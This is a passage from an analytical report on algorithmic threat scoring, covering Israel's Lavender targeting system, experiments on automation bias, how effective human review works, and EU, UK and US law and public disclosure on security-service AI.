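The six officers, all unnamed, served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generates targets. They said Lavender learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features included changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

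In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check of the evidence against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Four of the officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said that from then on they treated Lavender's choice almost as an order and did not have to examine the evidence behind it. The figure of 20 seconds per name comes from a senior officer, "B.", describing his own work. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A separate check covered expected civilian deaths, but two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

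37,000 names × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

37,000 names × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly marked

At that speed, a hundred officers could review the whole list in about two hours. If each name took an hour, they would need a month of twelve-hour days.

The estimate of 3,700 wrongly listed people is rough, because the list changed constantly and 37,000 was its peak. The report also does not establish how many of the people on the list the army attacked. If the sample contained 400 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The definition of an error matters more. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker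 on the list as correctly identified.

A precision of 90 per cent is more plausible for Lavender than for a search for lone attackers, because militants were much more common. If 30,000 of the 2.3 million residents were militants, Lavender would have to flag militants at about 680 times the rate it flagged everyone else to reach that precision. That is demanding, but a search for 50 attackers among 50 million adults would need a ratio of nearly a million for even half its flags to be correct.

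Precision also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above 90 and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 17,000 people, 30 per cent of whom are not militants. The list nearly doubles, but the number of non-militants on it rises from 1,000 to 6,100. This increase could not be detected from a sample taken at the higher threshold. B. recalled that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

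Checking the target's sex could do little to prevent such errors. B. thought most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A man passes the check whether or not he is a militant, so among men it adds no information (its likelihood ratio is 1).

The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. That would leave little time for strikes under an approval that came two weeks into the war. Another said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems a few weeks later. The number of deaths that resulted from unchecked scores could differ greatly depending on which account is right.

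### The army's reply

The Israeli army (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. The IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage of every strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

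In a longer statement, IDF (2024), the military says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the only basis for identifying him as a target. The IDF argues that the software reduces mistakes by helping analysts find relevant information. It updated the statement in October 2026 and still calls the reports "completely false".

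Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if commanders waived the rules or staff ignored them under pressure. The two sides agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected militants, and that a person acts between the software's output and the bombing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

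The IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 Magazine obtained the footage. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing a different system from Lavender, but the software he described identified militants, which the IDF later said it does not use AI to do.

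The army's records could settle most of the dispute, but the IDF's long statement gives no review times or refusal rates. Software of this kind can log how long an analyst keeps a file open, which documents they read and whether they approve the name. The officers are right about the practice if the logs for October and November 2023 show a typical review of 20 seconds and almost no refusals, and the army is right if analysts regularly opened the underlying intercepts and refused many names. Outsiders with security clearance could also re-examine a random sample of the people struck.

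### What has emerged since

The early reports of decisions within seconds are now disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and conclude that those reports were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They make this point only in a footnote, and it contradicts the officers less than it seems to, because B. also said that the army knew about the 10 per cent error rate and accepted it.

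The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes two effects of the software. It affects how a person responds to a recommendation, and it increases the number of targets an army can find and attack. Even if reviewers caught every wrong name, the software could lead to many more strikes on lawful targets and to more deaths among the people near them.

The same pressure is growing in the United States. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, did with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. US forces reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran in 2026, giving commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. If the number of targets grows faster than the number of reviewers, reviewers have less time for each target.

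### Experiments on automation bias

B. described following a protocol, so his account cannot show how people behave when they are free to disagree with a machine. Experiments can test this, but few resemble counterterrorism work.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide, within 7 or 10 seconds, whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then saw a recommendation that was right or wrong at random and supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because many participants had good reason to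 want help after getting only about half of the practice rounds right.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

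Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion, a tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is good. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant, and so to count people who kept a correct answer as having rejected the advice. The number of rounds analysed is about what the design would produce if every easy round with AI advice were included.

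The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but the result suggests that telling reviewers a system is 90 per cent accurate could make them less likely to question it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their 135 laboratory and 423 online participants watched eight images flash by, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy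 in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

These results probably differ from the cadets' partly because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for two-thirds of a second. The tasks also differed in other ways, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that theirs does not resemble real military procedures.

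Even professionals who see the evidence themselves can be misled by a wrong suggestion from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 per cent. B. described a similar change among officers, who checked Lavender's results at first but relaxed once the results usually seemed right.

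### Police, soldiers and caseworkers

Professionals often defer less to software when the task is from their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer.

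In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on three imaginary crimes. A mock AI predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where to go. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their own intuition, and explanations of the advice made no difference. In counterterrorism, an officer who already suspects someone may likewise treat a high score as confirmation and dismiss a low one, so the software would correct few of the officer's mistakes.

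Evidence from real decisions is rarer. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the state should intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores, ignored those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match the software. They complained that it relied too much on old records and left out the context. Discussing the cases gave them a chance to raise these objections, which a 20-second check would not.

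*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the experiment closest to Lavender, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to harm many civilians. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

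This is good evidence that Israeli soldiers do not automatically trust a machine, but weaker evidence about what happened in Gaza, because participants knew that nobody would die and no commander was demanding more targets. Soldiers can also distrust software more than a human analyst and still approve bad recommendations from both. If B. is right that the army required officers to check only the target's sex, their private doubts would have made little difference. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to senior commanders' decisions, not to automation bias in the operator, when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves.

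### What makes a review effective

Human review is a second test, applied to the people the software has flagged. Its likelihood ratio is

share of right flags the reviewer keeps ÷ share of wrong flags the reviewer keeps

Suppose the software produces 1,000 flags, of which 900 are right.

| What the reviewer does | Right flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Refusal rate | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
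| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 0% | 90% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 810 | 90 | 10% | 90% |
| Examines the evidence and catches 80% of errors | 855 | 20 | 12.5% | 98% |

If reviewers never refuse a flag, the review changes nothing. Even frequent refusals may not help, since refusing flags at random does not change precision. An agency therefore needs to record refusals and test whether they are correct. It could plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

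Reviewers need enough time to catch errors. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. An article published by the CIA (2026) warns that the agency's analysts may also accept AI-generated content uncritically under time pressure or a heavy workload. An agency that cannot spend an hour on each name can raise the score threshold and review a shorter list.

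Reviewers also need to see the underlying evidence, preferably including something the software did not use. For example, an analyst who hears a teenager answer a militant's phone has learned something that the call records may not contain. Forming an opinion before seeing the score may also help. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's estimate, and changed their prediction in only a minority of cases. But Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the robot, so this precaution is not enough by itself.

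Reviewers must be free to reject a name. If approving a name takes one click and rejecting it requires a written defence to an impatient commander, even a well-informed officer will let doubtful cases through. The same happens when superiors judge staff by how many targets they produce.

Finally, reviewers should see some cases the software did not flag, mixed in with the flagged ones and without a label. Even a small sample will show whether reviewers can tell flagged people from everyone else, though it will seldom reveal a missed attacker. Mixing the cases also makes it harder for reviewers to assume that everyone in the queue is there for a good reason.

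### Does the reviewer mainly take the blame?

A sceptic could argue that the human reviewer is there to be responsible when something goes wrong. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement can become "increasingly procedural" when AI makes recommendations faster than people can question them. B.'s account fits this worry. He said he added no value "apart from being a stamp of approval", yet his approval allowed the army to say that a human had made the decision.

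The argument does not hold for review in general. EU staff drop about five in six of the flags on air passengers. The caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the software. In an experiment, the Dutch police officers did not simply follow the software's recommendations either. On the evidence of +972 Magazine's report, review of Lavender's output gave the decisions an appearance of human control, but there is no sign that the reviewers took the blame. The report does not describe the army punishing any officer for approving a name that Lavender had wrongly marked.

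Another objection to human review is that people can make the results worse. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and the desire for revenge can distort judgment, which is a reason to use the software as one check among several, but not to stop people from checking the software. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews had habitually relied on the system's automatic settings.

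People also made important choices about Lavender, though often to widen its use. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". Others chose the threshold, the definition of a militant and the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. If the officers' account is accurate, the decision to stop requiring anyone to look at the evidence mattered more than whether the last person took 20 seconds or two minutes.

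## What does the law require, and whom does it leave out?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when software decides alone, so an official's quick approval may be enough to avoid them. The EU's highest court has partly closed this loophole by ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision. But most of the relevant laws exempt national security work, so they don't cover some of the systems whose mistakes do the most harm.

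### When is a score itself a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One example is the rejection of an online loan application by software alone. The article makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

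A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers police work against crime. Its Article 11 has a similar ban, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. The directive also forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion.

An organisation might try to avoid either ban by having one body calculate the score and another act on it. The CJEU considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman known as "OQ" a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

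The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the bank grants credit. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

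The ruling would probably have helped Sergio Ramirez, the Californian car buyer whom TransUnion's software confused with someone on a government list, if he had lived in the EU. If dealers nearly always turned away customers the software flagged, the flag itself could count as the decision, and TransUnion would have to explain the logic behind it.

How far the ruling extends depends on how people use a score. As Verfassungsblog notes, the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. They did not say how often a bank must follow a score for the score to count as the decision. Airline passenger flags are unlikely to count as decisions, since European staff drop about five in six of them. Lavender's output probably would count if EU law applied and if, as the Israeli officers say, they approved it almost automatically.

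The SCHUFA ruling may not apply to security services. It interprets only the GDPR, which does not cover police work against crime. A court could read the police directive the same way, since the wording is similar, but neither law covers national security work, which is outside the scope of EU law. If an intelligence service scores someone and its own officers act on the score, that person cannot rely on the ruling.

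The law is less clear if the service passes its score to the police. The same gap that the judges closed for borrowers arises here, because the directive covers what the police do next but not the body whose officials can explain the score.

### What may the software analyse?

Other rulings limit which data the software can search. On 6 October 2020 the CJEU ruled on British, French and Belgian surveillance laws. The national courts that referred the cases worried that the CJEU's earlier rulings had taken away a tool governments considered necessary for national security, according to eucrim's *CJEU data retention allowed exceptional cases*.

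The governments argued that the CJEU could not review these laws because they concerned national security. The judges disagreed, at least where a law requires telecoms companies to keep, analyse or hand over data. The EU's rules on confidential communications do not apply if a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on companies, so whether an intelligence service has to follow EU law can depend on how it gets its data.

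One of these cases, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned the French law behind the algorithms that search connection data for signs of terrorism. The CJEU treated the automated analysis of everyone's data as a particularly serious intrusion, whatever officials later do with the results. It nevertheless allowed such analysis under these conditions:

- The country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
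- The analysis lasts no longer than strictly necessary.
- A court or independent body can review the decision to use it, and its ruling is binding.
- The models and criteria are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and do not rely on sensitive data alone.
- A person re-examines each match before the authorities take any action that harms the individual.

The criteria must also be good enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism. Taken literally, this standard is hard to meet. In the earlier example of 50 attackers among 50 million adults, only about one in 1,100 people flagged by even a very good test was an attacker. That may justify a second look, but it is hardly enough for reasonable suspicion. The 2022 ruling on airline passengers took a similar approach, allowing a broad search but requiring a proper human check of the results.

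The German states of Hesse and Hamburg both passed laws allowing police to use software to search and link data they already held. Police in Hesse had been doing this with software from the American company Palantir. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for such analysis.

The judges treated data fusion as an intrusion separate from the original collection of the data. Suppose a woman reports a burglary and later witnesses a car accident involving a terrorism suspect. Each record is harmless, but software that links them could make her look like one of the suspect's contacts. The danger grows with the amount of data and the power of the software, so the legal threshold must rise too.

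If a law lets the police search almost any data with almost any method, it must require a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as a person's life or freedom. A law that restricts the data and methods can set a lower threshold. The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems and of software that assesses how dangerous a person is, as most threat scores do.

The ruling did not ban Palantir's software, which Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also use. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a campaign group involved in the earlier case, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law. Supporters say the software quickly finds links that officers would otherwise have to search for one database at a time.

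Critics also object to relying on an American company for sensitive police work. Palantir says its customers control their own data. A German-made replacement would address the worry about foreign influence but not the constitutional problem, because the woman in the example would look just as suspicious in German software.

### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software as well as the use of personal data. Since February 2025, it has banned the police from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. They may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Both quotations come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the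 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The ban does not cover crime forecasting in general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains. According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Commission's guidelines give an example of what is banned: predicting crime solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions police who predict riots or terrorism using only biometric data.

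The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on the word "solely". Seisint's terrorism score combined age, gender, ethnicity and credit history with "investigational data". The ban would almost certainly cover police use of such a score today if it left out the investigational data, but including that data would let a police force argue that the score also relied on facts about crime. A fact such as a purchase of explosives would support that argument much better than a shared address.

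The Act classes many other police tools as high-risk, so the police can use them if they and the supplier meet certain requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists AI that assesses someone's risk of offending and AI that profiles people during criminal investigations. It also covers tools that assess whether a traveller entering the EU poses a security risk.

An example in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guide closely resembles a search for lone attackers. Software analyses people's posts, language and contacts to flag possible extremist affiliation. The Commission classes the software as high-risk and says it is not banned social scoring because the monitoring is targeted. The example does not address the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone. If the police treated a flag as a prediction that someone would commit an attack, with no other facts about a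 crime, using the software could come close to breaking that ban.

The same guide does not class software as high-risk if it predicts where burglaries will happen without assessing individuals. Software that looks for transactions suggesting terrorist financing is not high-risk either, unless it then assesses the people behind them. Such software can therefore score a bank transfer under lighter rules until it adds enough personal data to create a profile.

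The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, accuracy standards, record-keeping and human oversight. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stay alert to automation bias. These requirements could make the review of threat scores more than a formality. However, they do not apply to the tools listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The original date was 2 August 2026.

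The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. European Parliament Research reported that only one standard had come out by October 2026. There are good practical reasons to wait for the standards, but in the meantime the police can use these tools without the new safeguards.

### The same tool in different hands

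The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who uses the software, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also be exempt.

Suppose a company sells the software in the Commission's example, which flags possible extremists from their posts. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage of the Act, shows how the rules change with the use:

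| Who uses the software, and for what | Does the AI Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The police, to find suspects in a criminal investigation | Yes, as a high-risk system |
| An intelligence service, only for national security | No, even if the company designed it for the police |
| The police, after borrowing a tool built for an intelligence service | Yes |
| Both, because the company sells it for both purposes | The company must comply, but the intelligence service's own use stays exempt |

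The software might give a man the same score whoever uses it. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, police who use the software must have trained staff who can overrule its flags. The Act requires nothing of an intelligence service that uses it, although national law might.

The line is especially hard to draw for terrorism, which is both a crime and a threat to national security. An analyst at a joint counterterrorism centre could run the same search for a criminal investigation and for an intelligence assessment. The word "exclusively" should stop the police from claiming the exemption for mixed work, but an outsider would have trouble checking what a particular search was for.

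The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, left a similar gap in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. The national security activities must still respect existing international law, including human rights law, but the convention adds no specific duty to test or review the threat scores they use.

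### Britain's rules for intelligence services

Britain's data protection law covers its intelligence services. A separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 bars MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from making solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless the law requires or authorises the decision, the person consents or the decision concerns a contract. After a decision authorised by law, the service must tell the person, who then has a month to ask for a new decision involving a human. People can also ask for the reasoning behind a result that a service has applied to them.

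These rights go further than the EU's data protection laws, which do not cover intelligence services. But the services can disregard them when national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister is conclusive proof that it does. A person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal against the certificate, but is unlikely to do so if they never learn of the score.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the police more freedom to make solely automated decisions, meaning those without "meaningful human involvement". They must normally tell the person affected and offer a human review. They can skip these steps if national security or an investigation requires it, as long as somebody reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

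The 2025 Act sets a weaker test for intelligence services than for the police. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Someone who has 20 seconds to approve a name has that opportunity. The same check might fail the police test, which requires meaningful human involvement, if the reviewer looks only at the target's sex.

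Ministers can also place joint work by the police and an intelligence service under the intelligence services' rules. This makes it easier for the two to share one set of data, but it extends those looser rules to some police work.

### The American rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the director of the White House budget office, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or safety. This can be true with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having a person approve the result. On this point the memo is broader than the EU's ban on solely automated decisions.

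Vought's memo lists many counterterrorism uses as presumed high-impact. In law enforcement, these include assessing the risk individuals pose, identifying suspects and monitoring social media. The list also includes risk assessments of foreigners seeking to enter the country and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. If an American agency had arrested someone over the mistranslated "good morning" post, the translation software would probably have counted as high-impact.

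Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop it must review the assessment. They must then monitor the AI, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

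The rules have several gaps that matter for threat scoring:

- An official can decide that a tool on the list is not a principal basis for decisions. The FBI could argue that a score which only orders the queue of tips does not decide anything, though this would be harder to argue for posts that nobody reads because of their score.
- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.
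- The definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. The Automated Targeting System's travel rules may therefore fall outside the memo, even if they flag more harmless people than a trained model would.
- The memo creates no rights for the public, so a traveller cannot sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

In his memo, Vought also recognises that software can cause harm when it "silently declines to take an action", such as when a tip about a real attacker gets a low score. European rules on automated decisions mainly protect the person being scored, so they offer little to victims of an attack the software missed.

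The memo's largest gap concerns national security. It does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and military command. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact requirements for their other systems, though Vought encourages them to comply. The FBI has both police and intelligence functions, so different rules may apply to similar tools in different parts of the bureau.

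The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with a separate framework for AI in national security. It banned some uses and required safeguards for others, including labeling someone a known or suspected terrorist if the label could affect the person's freedom, immigration status or ability to enter the country.

The 2024 framework's current status is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies, and that April Vought's memo replaced the guidance for civilian agencies. For national security systems, the memo refers agencies to older Pentagon and intelligence policies and doesn't mention the framework. The memo doesn't repeal the framework, but an agency that ignored it would have little reason to expect the White House to object.

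### Suppliers can set limits too

Where the law exempts a security service, a supplier's contract may be the only outside limit on its software. Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200 in 2025, but only after journalists had reported the mass storage of Palestinians' phone calls, so the terms had not prevented the data from being collected.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Its rival OpenAI almost immediately announced an agreement with the department.

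Anthropic's condition would have done little for people abroad, because it concerned domestic surveillance and the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A supplier can enforce its terms only if it finds out what the customer is doing, which is difficult when the work is secret. If it withdraws, the customer may find another company or build its own software. Private limits can delay a programme and bring it to public attention, but a company can change them whenever it likes, and the people the software scores have no say in them.

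### Should security services be exempt?

The EU's official reasons for the exemption, in Recital 24, are that national security is the sole responsibility of each country and has its own operational needs and national rules. For military uses, the EU considers international law the more suitable framework. There is also a practical argument for secrecy, since an attacker who learns that he has been flagged, or which behaviour led to the flag, can change his plans.

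A service that is exempt from one law can still be bound by other rules. In France, a service using algorithms needs the prime minister's permission twice before it learns a name, a stricter procedure than the one for most police tools. Applying a general AI law to such a system might add paperwork without making it safer.

These arguments justify keeping some information from the public and from the person scored. They are much less convincing as reasons to skip accuracy tests or proper human review, because a service can carry out both in secret. The case for an exemption also assumes good national rules, but the AI Act exempts a service even if its country has almost none. A wrong score used by an exempt body can also do far more harm than one used by a bank, because it may lead to detention or an air strike rather than a refused loan.

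A narrower exemption would let a service withhold its criteria and delay telling people they have been flagged, but still require it to measure its errors and show the results to inspectors with security clearance. Inspectors would need the power to stop a system that failed. Officials may object that this would slow them down in an emergency, which is a good reason to let them act first and face the review soon afterwards, as British police can, but not to omit the review.

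## How much can the public find out about these systems?

The public can often learn that a threat-scoring system exists and roughly what it is for, but seldom how often it is wrong. Outsiders get their information from official lists, records requests, leaks, lawsuits, reverse engineering and inspectors with access to secrets. The FBI is a useful test of official disclosure, because the law requires a yearly list of its AI uses and its leaders discuss them willingly.

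### What the FBI lists

US agencies publish inventories of their AI under a 2020 executive order that Congress later turned into law. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, which covers the FBI, had 241 entries for 2024. The department called this a 1,507 per cent increase on 2023, which means the earlier list had only 15. The department is unlikely to have adopted more than 200 new tools in a year, so most of the growth probably reflects better reporting.

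The FBI's entries rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). Some of this increase is late reporting. All three entries labelled as facial recognition give 2025 as the year of deployment, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years.

The FBI classed nine of the 50 as high-impact, a category for which the White House memo requires extra safeguards. The nine verify identities, match faces and other biometric data, translate languages and track vehicles, according to Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk. Her summary doesn't mention tip scoring, but it is too short to show whether the FBI left it out of the nine. If the FBI did, the bureau does not think that a score given to every tip needs those safeguards.

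When the department posted the list in January 2026, the FBI was already using all nine, but the required risk steps were not complete for any of them. The impact assessments were unfinished, and work on fail-safes and monitoring was still in progress.

The entries also leave out most of what a reader would need to judge a tool. Critics cited in Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* want to know what data the FBI's models were trained on, how the bureau tested them, how often they are wrong in its own work and whether their accuracy falls over time. Eight of the nine high-impact tools run on products from suppliers the list does not name. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, complained to FedScoop about vague descriptions such as "data outlier detection". That phrase could describe either a program that finds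 duplicate invoices or one that flags people for unusual travel.

The department acknowledges that the inventory is incomplete. It withheld some information, but says it followed the standards of freedom of information law and preferred to publish part of an entry rather than omit it entirely. It also combines some tools shared by several of its offices into single entries, which makes it harder to see how the FBI uses them.

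### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tools. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, but not all replied. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Energy relabeled two high-impact tools as "not high-impact", which removed the requirements without changing the tools. The Justice Department had posted no update.

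It still had not done so in August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), which counts it among the agencies that missed the deadline. The FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said that a review board examines each use and tests it in several settings, but the results are not public. The nine tools may now meet the rules, or the FBI may have relabelled them, obtained waivers, switched them off or kept using them without complying. An updated inventory should show which, since agencies have to report waivers and changes of category publicly.

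Noyes also said that the FBI had 139 approved uses, 89 more than on the January list. A spokesperson said that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, which suggests that many were new. Others may have been withheld or merged with department-wide entries.

Her figure supports the one that Patel, the FBI's director, gave two months later, in October, when Casiano reported him saying that the bureau had passed its 140th use. He had earlier put the total above 125 after 16 months in the job, in a video quoted on PolitiQuote's *Kash Patel*, so the three numbers form a plausible sequence. But he was wrong to say that the FBI had only two or three test uses in its whole history when he took over, since the department's inventory for 2024 lists 19.

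The public could learn little about threat scoring even from a correct total number of uses, because an assistant for the IT help desk and a model that ranks thousands of tips a day each count as one use.

### How much more could an inventory contain?

The Department of Homeland Security does similar work and has published more. Its 2024 AI inventory included several technical metrics, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. It listed 158 active uses, compared with 67 uses in the previous year's inventory. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* points out that the department's total leaves out classified tools. The inventory still shows that a security agency can publish some technical detail, at least about unclassified tools.

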